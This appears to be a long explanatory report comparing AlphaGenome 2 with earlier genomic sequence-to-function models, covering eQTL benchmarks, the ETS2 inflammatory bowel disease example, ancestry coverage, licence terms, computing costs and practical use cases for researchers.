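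A high score from AlphaGenome 2 is therefore much more informative than a low one. The test has nine controls per causal variant, so a variant has a 10% chance of being causal before the model scores it. For variants that score above the threshold, the chance rises to 90%. The variants below it are 700 causal variants and 8,967 controls, so the chance falls only to 7%. A low score is not a good reason for a geneticist to drop a variant from a shortlist.

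The recall figure also does not measure how well AlphaGenome 2 distinguishes the 28 cell types. Many eQTLs act in several kinds of immune cell. If 800 of the 1,000 variants acted in nearly all of the 28 types, a model that made the same prediction for every cell type could still find 300 of them. Some of AlphaGenome 2's gain may come from better predictions for these shared variants. A stricter test would use only variants that alter expression in one cell type but not in closely related ones, and would check whether the model identifies the right cell type.

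Immune cells are among the easiest human cells to study because researchers can get them from a blood sample. Public collections of single-cell data also include many blood cells, so AlphaGenome 2 had plenty of relevant training data. Geneticists would benefit most from a model in the tissues where its predictions are hardest to test. For a rare type of neuron, for example, AlphaGenome 2 could be less accurate, and there are few single-cell eQTLs from neurons to check its predictions against.

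TenK10K's variants alter the expression of a gene in a blood cell, and most such changes probably cause no disease, so 财经网's *谷歌DeepMind发布新一代基因组AI模型* (2026) is wrong to report the 30% as an identification rate for disease-causing variants. Gayoso and colleagues report that the variants eQTL studies find differ systematically from those behind complex traits. Known eQTLs tend to lie close to the genes they affect, where the first AlphaGenome's expression predictions were strongest. If AlphaGenome 2 has the same bias, its recall will be lower for GWAS variants in distant enhancers.

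Donor ancestry may also affect benchmark results. Newzroom dot Africa cites a 2025 review that found more than 90% of GWAS published by 2023 studied people of European descent, and reports that Google DeepMind has not specified how much of AlphaGenome 2's single-cell data comes from people of African ancestry. In principle, AlphaGenome 2 can score a variant found only in African populations, because scoring does not require data from anyone who carries the variant. The first AlphaGenome did fairly well at predicting effects on chromatin accessibility in people of African ancestry. But an eQTL benchmark can include only variants that its donors carry. Blocks of linked variants also tend to be shorter in African populations, so a benchmark with more African donors would probably have more reliable answers.

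### Specialised single-cell models

Gayoso and colleagues also compared AlphaGenome 2 with two specialised single-cell models, most likely scooby and Decima. AlphaGenome 2 did better than both at predicting the effects of eQTLs and at linking distant enhancers to genes. The table lists the main comparisons.

| Task | Opponents | Result for AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding putatively causal variants in 28 immune cell types | First AlphaGenome, fine-tuned | 30%, against 16% |
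| Direction of effect in the same cell types | First AlphaGenome, fine-tuned | 43%, against 23% |
| Effects of eQTLs on expression | Two specialised single-cell models | Better than both |
| Linking distant enhancers to genes | First AlphaGenome, fine-tuned, and the two specialised models | Better than all three |
| Differences in regulation between cell types | Unconditioned and late-conditioned models | Substantially better |
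| Changes in expression as a stem cell matures | First AlphaGenome | Better |

The specialised models had an advantage because their training included the datasets used in the test. They could learn how a particular laboratory's method affects RNA counts, as well as which genes are active in its cells. AlphaGenome 2 outperformed them even on datasets it had not been trained on, using its cell encoder and no fine-tuning.

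This is stronger evidence for AlphaGenome 2 than beating models that had never been trained on the data. Gayoso and colleagues had found no such improvement in earlier single-cell and conditioned models. But a dataset can be new to the model without containing new kinds of cell. The encoder learned from 107 million human RNA profiles, so it had probably processed many cells similar to those in any new study of blood. Success on a new blood dataset is therefore limited evidence of how well the model would perform on a cell type that no public collection covers.

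### Enhancers, accessibility and maturing cells

A researcher can look for an enhancer-gene link by disrupting the enhancer in a sequence-to-function model's input. If the model predicts 100 units of a gene's RNA in macrophages, and 70 after the researcher scrambles the enhancer's letters, the score is log2(70 / 100) = −0.51, which suggests that the enhancer raises the gene's expression. If the prediction for T cells falls only from 100 to 99, their score is −0.01 and the link is probably specific to macrophages. A model that hardly distinguishes the two cell types would give nearly the same score in both.

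Gayoso and colleagues describe AlphaGenome 2's enhancer-gene linking as state of the art. The first AlphaGenome had already come within 1% of the specialised ENCODE-rE2G model, which left little room for improvement on that test. There was more room for improvement on enhancers over 100,000 letters from the gene, whose effects the first model underestimated. A better overall score would not show whether AlphaGenome 2 has corrected this, because a model can rank the right enhancer first and still predict too small an effect.

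Links in particular cell types are also hard to verify. The most direct evidence comes from silencing or editing an enhancer in its natural place, but nobody has done this in most of the hundreds of cell types for which AlphaGenome 2 can predict a link.

Gayoso and colleagues report substantial advances in predicting chromatin accessibility tracks and the effects of variants on accessibility in particular cell types. The first AlphaGenome was already better at predicting variant effects on accessibility than on expression. A variant usually changes accessibility near its own position, so predicting the change doesn't require identifying which distant gene the variant affects. AlphaGenome 2 was also trained on data from many more cell types.

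Лищук illustrates AlphaGenome 2's greater specificity with the changes in gene expression as a stem cell matures. This is a demanding test because successive stages of development share most of their active genes. Suppose that a gene's RNA rises from 10 to 20, 40 and then 80 units over four stages. A model that predicted the average, 37.5, at every stage would still correctly place the gene well below one with 1,000 units, and could do well in a comparison across genes. But it would miss the eightfold increase. A researcher studying how blood cells mature needs to know how expression changes between stages, and errors in predicting those changes can also hide the effect of a variant that acts at only one stage.

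### Splicing

Splicing is the output least likely to have improved in AlphaGenome 2. Gayoso and colleagues claim their main advances for gene expression and chromatin accessibility. The new single-cell RNA data contain no information about splicing, and AlphaGenome 2 has splicing measurements for fewer human conditions than the first model. Its condition-specific splice site predictions could still help with variants that affect splicing in only one tissue.

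The TenK10K results do not measure splicing performance. A splicing fault can lower a gene's total RNA and so appear as an eQTL, but a test based on total expression will miss the fault if the cell makes the same amount of RNA with one exon missing. The first AlphaGenome was strong on splicing but did not lead on every test. Pangolin beat it on one splicing assay, and SpliceAI beat it in BEND 2.0. A geneticist who suspects a splicing fault still has good reason to run one of those specialised models alongside either version of AlphaGenome.

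### Rivals outside the comparison

Gayoso and colleagues do not name Corgi, GPN-Star, Evo 2, Nucleotide Transformer v3 or VariantFormer as comparison models for their eQTL and enhancer-gene results. Borzoi is represented indirectly if the specialised models are scooby and Decima, since both are fine-tuned versions of it.

Corgi would be the most natural model to add, since researchers could enter the regulator levels of each TenK10K cell type and run the same test. Both models use early conditioning, so comparing them would help show how much of AlphaGenome 2's performance comes from its larger training data.

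GPN-Star can rank variants against controls, although it cannot distinguish one immune cell type from another. It beat the first AlphaGenome at picking out fine-mapped GWAS variants across 83 traits, and AlphaGenome 2's gain on eQTLs does not establish that it now outperforms GPN-Star on that task. Evo 2 did poorly on the same GWAS test, so it is less likely to outperform AlphaGenome 2 there.

Nucleotide Transformer v3 trailed the first AlphaGenome on most of BEND 2.0's functional tasks and would probably trail AlphaGenome 2 as well. VariantFormer's tissue-level predictions can't be matched to 28 cell types, but it could compete on a different test, predicting how expression varies from person to person. TenK10K has the genomes and RNA data needed for that test. A model that does well on single variants may not do well on the thousands of variants that each donor carries near their genes.

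## What cell-level resolution adds: new cell states and disease variants

A geneticist usually starts with one disease association and wants to know which variant causes it, which gene it acts on and in which cells. The first AlphaGenome could help when the answer differed between whole tissues. Bjerregaard and colleagues tested how well it predicts the difference in a gene's expression between two tissues, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.775 with the measured differences, compared with 0.594 for Nucleotide Transformer v3. They used measured expression to choose the comparison tissue, so the test covers differences already known to exist. But many diseases depend on one kind of cell within a tissue, or on cells that have just reacted to an infection, and the first model had few outputs for either.

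### What counts as a cell state

"Cell-level" here means that AlphaGenome 2 makes predictions for a type or state of cell, such as a gut macrophage or an activated T cell, rather than for each individual cell in a body. A researcher either picks a condition from the catalogue or supplies RNA profiles from a few dozen to 256 cells in the state of interest.

Pooling even a few dozen cells removes much of the noise. If an assay detects an average of 0.5 RNA molecules of a gene per cell, it will find none in about 60% of cells. Fifty cells yield about 25 molecules, with a random counting error of about 5, or 20%. With 256 cells, the error falls to about 9%. The encoder also uses many genes at once, so it can probably recognise a state from fewer cells than a researcher would need to measure any one gene accurately.

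The researcher still has to decide which cells belong together. A request with 128 resting and 128 activated T cells would probably produce a condition between the two states, which might not match any cell in the sample.

The RNA profile only describes the state of the cells, and the researcher enters the DNA separately. AlphaGenome 2 can therefore score a variant in a cell state that researchers have profiled in a single donor, whereas an eQTL study needs hundreds of donors, some with each version of the variant. Gayoso and colleagues present the model as a way of "turning observational atlases into variant effect maps".

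### *ETS2* and inflammatory bowel disease

Google DeepMind's main disease example is a stretch of chromosome 21 that geneticists first linked to disease more than ten years ago. It lies in a gene desert, a long region without genes, so its position gave few clues to its function. The stretch raises the risk of inflammatory bowel disease, ankylosing spondylitis (inflammation of the spine), primary sclerosing cholangitis (scarring of the bile ducts) and Takayasu's arteritis (inflammation of large arteries).

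For a time, the usual candidate was *PSMG1*, a gene close to the association. *Fine-mapping and molecular characterisation of primary sclerosing cholangitis genetic risk loci* cites a study that found *PSMG1* was more active in colon tissue from children with inflammatory bowel disease than in healthy colon. But diseased colon contains a different mix of cells, and inflammation changes the activity of many genes, so this difference is weak evidence about which gene the variant acts on.

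Stankey, Bourges and colleagues (2024), in *A disease-associated gene desert directs macrophage inflammation through ETS2*, identified a different gene, *ETS2*. The disease-associated region contains a super-enhancer, a dense cluster of enhancers, that is specific to macrophages and to monocytes, the blood cells that can mature into them. In *The role of ETS2 in macrophage inflammation*, the researchers explain that the risk version of the DNA binds more of a pioneer transcription factor, a protein that can attach to packed DNA and help to open it. This strengthens the super-enhancer, which acts on *ETS2* from a distance.

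*An ETS2 Enhancer Variant May Modulate Gene Expression*, a study of lupus patients in Italy, suggests that the variant rs2836882 in this region affects a binding motif for PU.1, a pioneer factor in this family of blood cells. The DNA around the variant is open in several kinds of immune cell, so open chromatin alone would not single out one cell type. But that DNA touches the *ETS2* promoter specifically in monocytes.

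Лищук reports that, from seven candidate variants, AlphaGenome 2 singled out one in a distant regulatory element and predicted that it overactivates *ETS2* in gut macrophages. A model trained only on whole colon tissue could have suggested a variant and a gene, but it could not have separated the macrophages from the cells around them.

Scoring seven variants in all 1,943 human conditions with single-cell expression data would take 15,544 predictions, assuming one for each variant and one shared reference prediction per condition. A researcher who already suspects that immune cells are involved could test a few dozen conditions instead.

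James Lee of the Francis Crick Institute, who led the 2024 research, compared 30 minutes of using AlphaGenome 2 to a year and a half of his group's work. He said the first AlphaGenome had not been very useful to his group. This is one laboratory's experience, but it fits the benchmarks, in which the first model had trouble with differences between closely related cells.

However, the 30 minutes replace only part of the work. The table compares the model's predictions with the laboratory findings, including the drug tests that Medical Xpress (2024) describes.

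| Question | AlphaGenome 2 | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Which gene does the association act on? | *ETS2*, with higher activity | *ETS2*, through a stronger super-enhancer |
| In which cells? | Gut macrophages | Monocytes and macrophages |
| What does extra *ETS2* do? | No output for this | Switches on inflammatory pathways, more strongly at higher doses |
| What happens when *ETS2* is disrupted? | No output for this | Macrophages lose key functions |
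| Could a drug help? | No output for this | MEK inhibitors reduced inflammation in macrophages and in patients' gut samples |

The model cannot fill in the last three rows, because it predicts only a variant's direct effects on DNA within its million-letter window. *ETS2* encodes a protein that controls other genes, many of them on other chromosomes. A researcher could use AlphaGenome 2 to predict that a macrophage makes more *ETS2*, but would need laboratory experiments to learn that the extra *ETS2* causes inflammation. Lee's team also had to find a drug. No specific *ETS2* blocker exists, so they looked for drugs that might lower its activity indirectly. MEK inhibitors, which doctors already prescribe for other conditions, looked promising. These drugs can harm other organs, so the team is working on delivering them directly to macrophages.

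### How much a known answer can prove

The *ETS2* finding came out in June 2024, more than two years before AlphaGenome 2. The model is unlikely to have memorised it, because it was trained on laboratory tracks, not lists of disease variants. But monocytes and macrophages are common in public datasets, so the training data probably showed that this enhancer is open in these cells and that they make *ETS2*. That would have made the cell type the easier part to predict. The model had to predict the effect of changing a single letter without having seen both versions, since the reference genome contains only one version of each variant.

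Google DeepMind also chose which case to present. Someone guessing at random among seven variants in each of ten such regions would have a 79% chance of finding the right variant at least once (1 − (6/7)^10). AlphaGenome 2 also identified the right gene, the right direction of effect and a plausible cell type, so luck is an unlikely explanation for this result. But a geneticist can't estimate how often the model would succeed on other regions without knowing how many the developers tried.

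The correct variant is also less certain than the correct gene. Both studies link the region to *ETS2*, but the bile duct study fine-mapped the same association to rs2836883, a different variant from the one in the lupus study. Because of linkage disequilibrium, association data alone may never separate the two variants, but a model can score each one separately. If its prediction and the laboratory evidence on binding favour the same variant, the case for that variant becomes stronger, though the prediction alone would not be enough to identify it.

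A fairer test would use every region that laboratories have solved, or a random sample of them, with the scoring rule fixed in advance. Suitable data now exist for inflammatory bowel disease. Open Targets' *Study of millions of cells reveals new way to understand genetic risk* (2026) announced a map of how genetic variation influences the disease in particular cells. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, Open Targets and Cambridge University Hospitals built the map from millions of cells and published it in *Nature* in June. Researchers could compare AlphaGenome 2's predictions with the genes and cell types in the map across many associations.

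### T cells before and after vaccination

The *ETS2* case concerns a cell type already in the catalogue. Google DeepMind's second example uses cell states from a new dataset, from a study of an mRNA COVID-19 vaccine. According to Лищук, AlphaGenome 2 used these unfamiliar data to distinguish vaccine-activated T cells from resting ones. It also predicted that a variant associated with severe COVID-19 disturbs gene activity more in the activated cells.

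To make such a comparison, a researcher submits the resting cells as one condition and the activated cells as another, then scores the same variant in both. The table gives an invented example, with predicted RNA in arbitrary units. The last row shows the average over all T cells if the vaccine has activated 5% of them.

| Cells | Reference letter | Alternative letter | Variant effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
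| Resting T cells | 20 | 19 | −0.07 |
| Activated T cells | 80 | 56 | −0.51 |
| All T cells, 5% activated | 23 | 20.85 | −0.14 |

A dataset that labels every cell in the sample "T cell" would give the last row, and a geneticist might well dismiss a score of −0.14. Even a model with a perfect T-cell track would have this problem, because the effect depends on what the cells are doing as well as their type.

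The scores are logarithmic, so a variant that lowered the gene's RNA by 5% in both states would score the same in both, even though the loss would be 1 unit in resting cells and 4 units in activated cells. Different scores therefore suggest that the variant itself acts differently in the two states.

The first half of the result is not very surprising, because activation changes a T cell's RNA considerably and the researcher gives the model that RNA. Ordinary clustering software can usually separate the two states as well. The result still shows that the cell encoder preserves the distinction in data from a study it had not processed before. The state itself was probably not new to the encoder, since its training data must include many activated T cells.

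The prediction about the severe-disease variant is more interesting but has less support. Confirming it would require measuring the target gene's RNA in T cells with each version of the variant, in both states. A T cell activated by a vaccine may differ from one fighting the virus in an infected lung, and the variant may affect severe disease through another cell type. The prediction gives immunologists a reason to start with activated T cells, but it does not yet explain why some people become seriously ill.

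Newzroom dot Africa reports that, given gene activity in one cell state, the model can predict measurements nobody has made for that state, such as accessibility or methylation. Лищук writes that the model can use this gene activity to predict other states of the same cells, which is probably a misunderstanding.

The *ETS2* region shows how fine these distinctions can be. In the bile duct study, the risk version was associated with higher *ETS2* expression in monocytes and in macrophages treated with IL-4, an immune signalling protein. The team used a statistical test called colocalisation to check whether the disease association and an eQTL shared one causal variant, and found no evidence that they did in 19 other states of stimulated macrophages.

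That could mean the variant acts in very few states, or that the data were too noisy to detect its effect in the others. Noise is quite likely, since most eQTLs in these macrophages are shared across states. A researcher could run AlphaGenome 2 on cells from each state and see whether the predicted effects differ. Similar scores would suggest that noise explains the missing results, while different scores would help identify which states to measure again with more donors.

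### Precomputed scores for nearly seven million variants

Many geneticists will not need to run the model themselves, because Gayoso and colleagues have already used it to predict enhancer-gene links across hundreds of human cell types and to score nearly seven million variants that are common or associated with a trait. For each trait, the results are meant to suggest which variants are causal, which genes they affect, in which direction and in which cells.

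The set of variants scored with AlphaGenome 2 is less than 0.1% the size of Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas, which contains the first model's predictions for all nine billion single-letter changes. The smaller set suits studies of common diseases, where the candidates are mostly common variants. A doctor investigating a child's undiagnosed disease would usually need the Atlas or a new run of AlphaGenome 2, because the variant is usually too rare to be in the set.

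An enhancer-gene link might show that a stretch of DNA controls some gene in macrophages but not in T cells, while the variant score shows whether a particular letter change in that stretch matters. Most changes in an enhancer probably do very little, so a variant can lie in a correctly linked enhancer and still be harmless.

Such a table could save a lot of work in type 2 diabetes, because several organs contribute to the disease. Beta cells in the pancreas release insulin, and the liver, muscle and fat respond to it. Suppose a block of linked variants raises the risk of diabetes, and one of them has a predicted score of −0.60 for a nearby gene in beta cells, −0.03 in liver cells and −0.02 in fat cells. A laboratory would edit that variant in beta cells first. The score's sign is also useful for choosing a treatment. If the risk version lowers the gene's activity, a treatment should probably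 restore it, whereas a drug that blocks the gene's protein could make the disease worse.

The beta-cell score would still not prove that beta cells cause the extra risk. The same variant might also raise the expression of a different gene in fat cells, with a score of 0.40, and AlphaGenome 2 doesn't predict blood sugar, so it couldn't show which of the two changes matters. Geneticists would have to check whether other variants that affect each gene also change the risk of diabetes.

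Searching hundreds of cell types also produces false leads. If a harmless variant had a 0.1% chance of a misleadingly high score in each cell type, and the errors were independent, it would have a 39% chance of at least one such score across 500 cell types. The true figure should be lower because predictions for related cell types are correlated. Still, a high score in a single unexpected cell type deserves more suspicion than similar scores across a group of related cell types. Listing the plausible cell types before looking at the scores is safer.

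### Cells that nobody has profiled

AlphaGenome 2 needs either a suitable reference condition or RNA from the cells in question, so its use is limited by what laboratories have managed to collect. Some cells are hard to obtain from living people, some survive the assay poorly, and some cell states last only minutes or hours. Neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, contain little RNA and break easily, and single-cell studies often undercount them. In the bile duct study, the *ETS2* association shared its likely cause with an association for neutrophil counts, and people with the risk version had fewer neutrophils. If neutrophils or the cells that produce them contribute to the effect on disease, a search of well-profiled cell types could miss that contribution and still produce a convincing result for macrophages.

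More precise cell types also do not solve the problem of predicting the combined effects of all a patient's variants. In The New York Times (2026), the computational biologist Katherine Pollard cautioned that the first AlphaGenome predicts the effect of a single mutation on one standard human genome, and she called predicting the combined effects "a much, much harder problem".

For now, the scores are most useful for deciding which experiment to do first. In a case like *ETS2*, a laboratory could edit the two or three top-scoring variants in macrophages and measure the predicted gene's expression, instead of testing every candidate in every type of gut cell. If none of those variants has an effect, the laboratory should test the others, since AlphaGenome 2 misses most causal variants at a strict threshold.

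### Ancestry coverage

AlphaGenome 2 may also work less well for some populations than for others. According to Newzroom dot Africa, Google DeepMind does not name any African datasets in its materials or specify how many single-cell profiles come from people of African ancestry. African populations have the greatest genetic diversity in the world, so the omission affects a large share of human variation.

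Risk scores built directly on GWAS results have a different problem. They are based on associations between variants and a disease in the people studied, and those associations can fail in a population with different patterns of inheritance. AlphaGenome 2's scores do not rely on such associations, and a transcription factor should recognise its motif in the same way in everyone.

Ancestry matters more for the choice of variants and for the surrounding DNA. A geneticist usually starts from a GWAS, and the participants in some of these studies are still overwhelmingly European. Newzroom dot Africa cites a 2022 analysis of blood pressure with about 1,029,000 European participants, while African cohorts such as AWI-Gen are far smaller. A variant that affects blood pressure mainly in African populations is therefore less likely to appear among the trait-associated variants that Gayoso and colleagues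 scored. Whether it appears among the common variants they scored depends on which populations they used to define "common".

People of African ancestry also differ from the reference sequence at more positions on average, so a variant is more likely to have others nearby that the standard prediction leaves out. A researcher can reduce this problem by entering a sequence that includes the nearby variants, though sequence-to-function models have a poor record of predicting the combined effects of variants.

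The cell profiles could also introduce bias. Infections, diet and medical treatment all affect the state of immune cells, so a catalogue built mostly from patients in a few rich countries may lack states that are common elsewhere, such as those found in people with repeated malaria infections. The cell encoder partly addresses this, because a laboratory in Kampala or Accra can submit profiles of its own patients' cells without retraining the model. The laboratory would still need to test some of the predictions, since the encoder may poorly represent states that were rare in its training data.

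## What each model covers, costs and permits in December 2026

A laboratory choosing among these models has to consider its budget and each model's licence as well as accuracy. A university hospital, for example, can use the first AlphaGenome for free in research but may not use it to diagnose a patient.

| Model | Input in letters | Finest resolution | Modalities | Species | How the user specifies the cell type | Downloadable weights | Commercial use |
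|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome 2 | 1,048,576 | 1 letter | Expression, transcription starts, splicing, accessibility, histone marks, transcription factor binding, methylation, contact maps | Human, mouse | One condition per prediction, from a catalogue or up to 256 human cells | Not yet | Private preview |
| First AlphaGenome | 1,048,576 | 1 letter | As above, without methylation | Human, mouse | Choice of fixed tracks | Yes, for non-commercial use | Paid licence through Google Cloud |
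| Borzoi | About 524,000 | 32 letters | Expression, transcription starts, accessibility, histone marks, transcription factor binding | Human, mouse | Choice of fixed tracks | Yes | Check Calico's licence |
| Scooby | About 524,000 | 32 letters | Expression, accessibility | Human | Embedding of a single cell | Yes | Check the developers' licence |
| Decima | About 524,000 | One value per gene | Expression | Human | Choice of 8,856 pseudobulks | Yes | Check Genentech's licence |
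| Evo 2 | 1,000,000 | 1 letter | Probabilities of DNA letters | All domains of life | Not possible | Yes | Allowed |
| Nucleotide Transformer v3 | About 1,000,000 | 1 letter | Probabilities of DNA letters, tracks such as expression and accessibility, gene annotations | 24 animals and plants for tracks | Choice of fixed tracks | Yes | Check InstaDeep's licence |

Toolome (2026), a directory of AI tools for biology, lists Evo 2's licence as permissive, so companies can build products on it. Developers sometimes license a model's code and weights separately, so both licences are worth checking. Google DeepMind released the first AlphaGenome's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but it restricts the weights to non-commercial use, and the code is of little use to a company without them.

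### Access to AlphaGenome 2

Researchers can use AlphaGenome 2 only through an application programming interface (API), which sends the DNA region, variant and condition to Google's servers and returns the predictions. Access is free for non-commercial research, but companies need a place in a private preview. According to *AlphaGenome 2 출시*, Google DeepMind will release the source code and weights once a journal has published the paper. *Nature* published the first AlphaGenome paper seven months after that model's launch, and a similar wait would put this release in about June 2027.

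AlphaGenome 2 is not open source. The software that sends requests to it has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a company reuse that software but gives it no rights to the model.

Until Google DeepMind releases the weights, laboratories cannot fine-tune AlphaGenome 2 or run it on their own computers. To get predictions for a new cell state, they must also send their cells' RNA profiles to Google, which the ethics approval for a patient study may not allow. Newzroom dot Africa reports that Google DeepMind's materials don't specify which regions host the API's data.

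The announcement of AlphaGenome 2 gave no query limits or commercial prices either. For the first model, Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* recommends the API for jobs that need thousands of predictions and advises against using it for more than a million. If AlphaGenome 2 has the same limit, and scoring one variant in one condition counts as one prediction, a million predictions would cover about 515 variants across all 1,943 human conditions with single-cell expression data. With the first model, a million predictions would cover a million variants in every tissue that model supports.

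### Commercial, clinical and training bans

Two Google DeepMind documents govern free use of the first AlphaGenome. The *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), in a version from June 2025, covers the API, and the *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) covers the downloadable weights. Both restrict free use to non-commercial work by individuals, universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes, and educational and government bodies, with an exception for journalism.

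Companies may not use the free version, even for non-commercial work. Universities may use it, but not for research on a company's behalf. They may publish the predictions in a scientific paper but may not pass them directly to a company. A geneticist with a drug company sponsoring the project should therefore sort out the licence before running the model.

Both documents also forbid clinical use and reliance on the predictions for medical advice, so a researcher may study a patient's variant, but a doctor may not use the score to diagnose or treat the patient. Google caps its total liability at $500, so a hospital that acted on a wrong prediction would bear nearly all of the cost.

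The rules on training other models differ between the API and the weights. The API terms bar users from training models similar to AlphaGenome for predicting variant effects. The terms for the weights appear less restrictive, because they let a university fine-tune the model or distil it into a new one, provided the result stays under the same non-commercial terms.

Newzroom dot Africa reports that Google DeepMind's code repository prohibits using AlphaGenome 2 for clinical decisions and training other machine-learning models on its outputs. Read literally, this would forbid even a simple classifier that combines AlphaGenome 2's scores, like the one Avsec and colleagues trained on the first model's scores to find causal eQTLs. Google DeepMind may not intend the restriction to go that far, but a laboratory planning such a classifier should ask first.

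Free access could also end or change during a long study. Google may start charging for the first model's API after a month's notice, and most changes to the terms for the weights take effect 14 days after Google posts them. A laboratory should record which model version it used and save the predictions its results depend on.

### Buying the first AlphaGenome

Companies can license the first AlphaGenome through Google Cloud, whose documentation page, *AlphaGenome*, sets out the conditions. They pay a fee negotiated privately with Google and rent the hardware. The model needs an NVIDIA A100 or H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. It runs in the customer's own Google Cloud project, where they can add processors when demand rises.

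The commercial version does not support fine-tuning, so a paying company has less freedom to adapt the model than a university that downloads it for free. Academic users already have tools for this. The *AlphaGenome PyTorch Documentation* describes a version of the first model for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with commands for fine-tuning and for predicting whole chromosomes. A biotechnology company that wanted to fine-tune on its own measurements from, say, diseased kidney cells would need to negotiate separate terms with Google or use a different model.

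The AlphaGenome Atlas launched in September 2026 without commercial access. Google DeepMind told reporters that companies would "soon" be able to license it through Google Cloud (Fortune, 2026). Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, would also have access.

European law treats research and commercial use differently (The Next Web, 2026). The European Union's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a commercial version may face rules that a research version does not. A paper in *npj Digital Medicine* argued in January that this exemption is hard to apply. Models like AlphaGenome illustrate the difficulty, because a university can use the same network for basic research that a company uses to search for drugs.

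### The computing cost of one condition at a time

AlphaGenome 2 needs a separate run for each condition, even in a batch request, while the first AlphaGenome needs only one run for all of them. The times in the table are estimates that assume a single processor and one second for either model to score a variant. The first model is slightly faster than that on an H100, and AlphaGenome 2's true speed may differ.

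| Task | First AlphaGenome, all tracks | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 variant in 1 condition | 1 second | 1 second |
| 1 variant in 1,943 conditions | 1 second | 32 minutes |
| 7 million variants in 500 conditions | 81 days | 111 years |
| 9 billion variants in 1,943 conditions | 285 years | 554,000 years |

With 10,000 processors, the computation in the last row would take about ten days for the first model and 55 years for AlphaGenome 2. Žiga Avsec of Google DeepMind has said a genome-wide atlas would have been impractical with AlphaGenome 2. The third row is close in size to the set of scores that Gayoso and colleagues precomputed. That is a large job, but a company like Google could easily manage it.

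The first column makes the first model look slightly better than it is, because that model has no single-cell expression outputs and cannot cover the same conditions however long it runs. But of the two, only the first model is affordable for searching a whole genome, so Google DeepMind has good reason to keep it in service.

Researchers with many variants can combine the two models. Scoring four million variants from one person's genome in 30 conditions with AlphaGenome 2 would take nearly four years on one processor. Using the Atlas first to cut the list to 1,000 would reduce AlphaGenome 2's running time to a little over eight hours. However, the first model may give a low score to a variant that acts only in one cell type, leading the researcher to discard it before AlphaGenome 2 can score it. A looser threshold in the first step reduces this risk but requires modestly more computing.

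### A clinic researcher with a suspected splicing variant

A researcher who finds an unfamiliar single-letter change deep inside an intron of an epilepsy gene, for example, can check it most quickly in the Atlas. Its website requires no programming, and lookups can run at higher rates than live predictions.

The researcher can also keep the patient's data within the hospital by downloading Atlas scores and searching them there, instead of sending variants to Google. Switzerland Omics (2026) lists Atlas downloads that include a 20.6-gigabyte file of the first model's splicing scores for single-letter changes and an 88.5-gigabyte file of AVI scores, the Atlas's overall ranking of variants. Both files fit on an ordinary hard drive.

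If the splicing score is high, the next step is to run the first AlphaGenome on the variant and use its predicted splice junctions to decide which faulty RNA to look for. SpliceAI or Pangolin can provide a second prediction.

For most cases like this one, the older model is a better starting point than AlphaGenome 2. AlphaGenome 2 is worth adding if the fault might occur in only one tissue and its catalogue has measured splicing data for that tissue.

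The researcher then has to test the RNA. If the patient's blood cells use the gene, sequencing their RNA may settle the question. For a gene active only in the brain, a laboratory can insert the relevant stretch of DNA into an artificial gene and see how cultured cells splice the resulting RNA. Evidence for a diagnosis has to come from tests like these because the terms forbid clinical use of the prediction. A for-profit clinic could not use the free version at all.

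### An immunologist with a GWAS locus

An immunologist is studying 40 linked variants that are associated with an autoimmune disease but have no obvious target gene. AlphaGenome 2 suits this problem best because the immunologist needs to know which kind of immune cell the causal variant affects.

The immunologist can start with Gayoso and colleagues' precomputed scores, since most of the 40 variants are probably common enough to be included. If the scores point to T cells, the immunologist can submit RNA profiles of resting and activated T cells from the laboratory's own samples and score all 40 variants in both states, for a total of 80 scores. Testing the variants across 30 immune conditions would take 1,200 scores, or about 20 minutes at one second each.

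The free API can handle a job of that size. Running the same 40 variants in all 1,943 conditions would require 77,720 scores and take nearly 22 hours.

An immunologist at a drug company would have to join the private preview or license the first AlphaGenome. The first AlphaGenome could still help find the target gene, but it covers immune cell types much less thoroughly. A laboratory that wants to train a model on its own single-cell data could use Scooby, since AlphaGenome 2 does not yet allow fine-tuning. Scooby requires more computing skill, and a company would need to check its licence.

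### A biologist studying another species

Both AlphaGenome models accept only human or mouse as the species. Researchers studying mice can use AlphaGenome 2's catalogue of mouse conditions but cannot submit single-cell RNA profiles, because the cell encoder works only with human cells.

The first AlphaGenome accepts any sequence of letters, so a biologist could enter a dog's DNA and label it human. The model would then predict how human cells would use that DNA. The prediction might be informative for an enhancer that works in much the same way in both species, but it would be a poor guide to features that evolved only in dogs. The biologist would need measurements from dogs to know which case applies.

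Nucleotide Transformer v3 is the first choice for the 24 animals and plants with tracks in its training data. A maize researcher, for instance, should check that it has maize tracks for the relevant tissue before relying on it. If those tracks are missing, a university laboratory with its own measurements could fine-tune either Nucleotide Transformer v3 or the downloadable AlphaGenome. AlphaGenome would require more caution because its training data covers only mammals.

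Evo 2 can estimate which DNA changes are likely to be harmful even in a species with no such measurements. A salmon breeder could use it to rank the mutations in a breeding population, and its licence allows this, including in commercial programmes. The breeder would still need RNA from muscle and liver to find out which tissue a mutation acts in.
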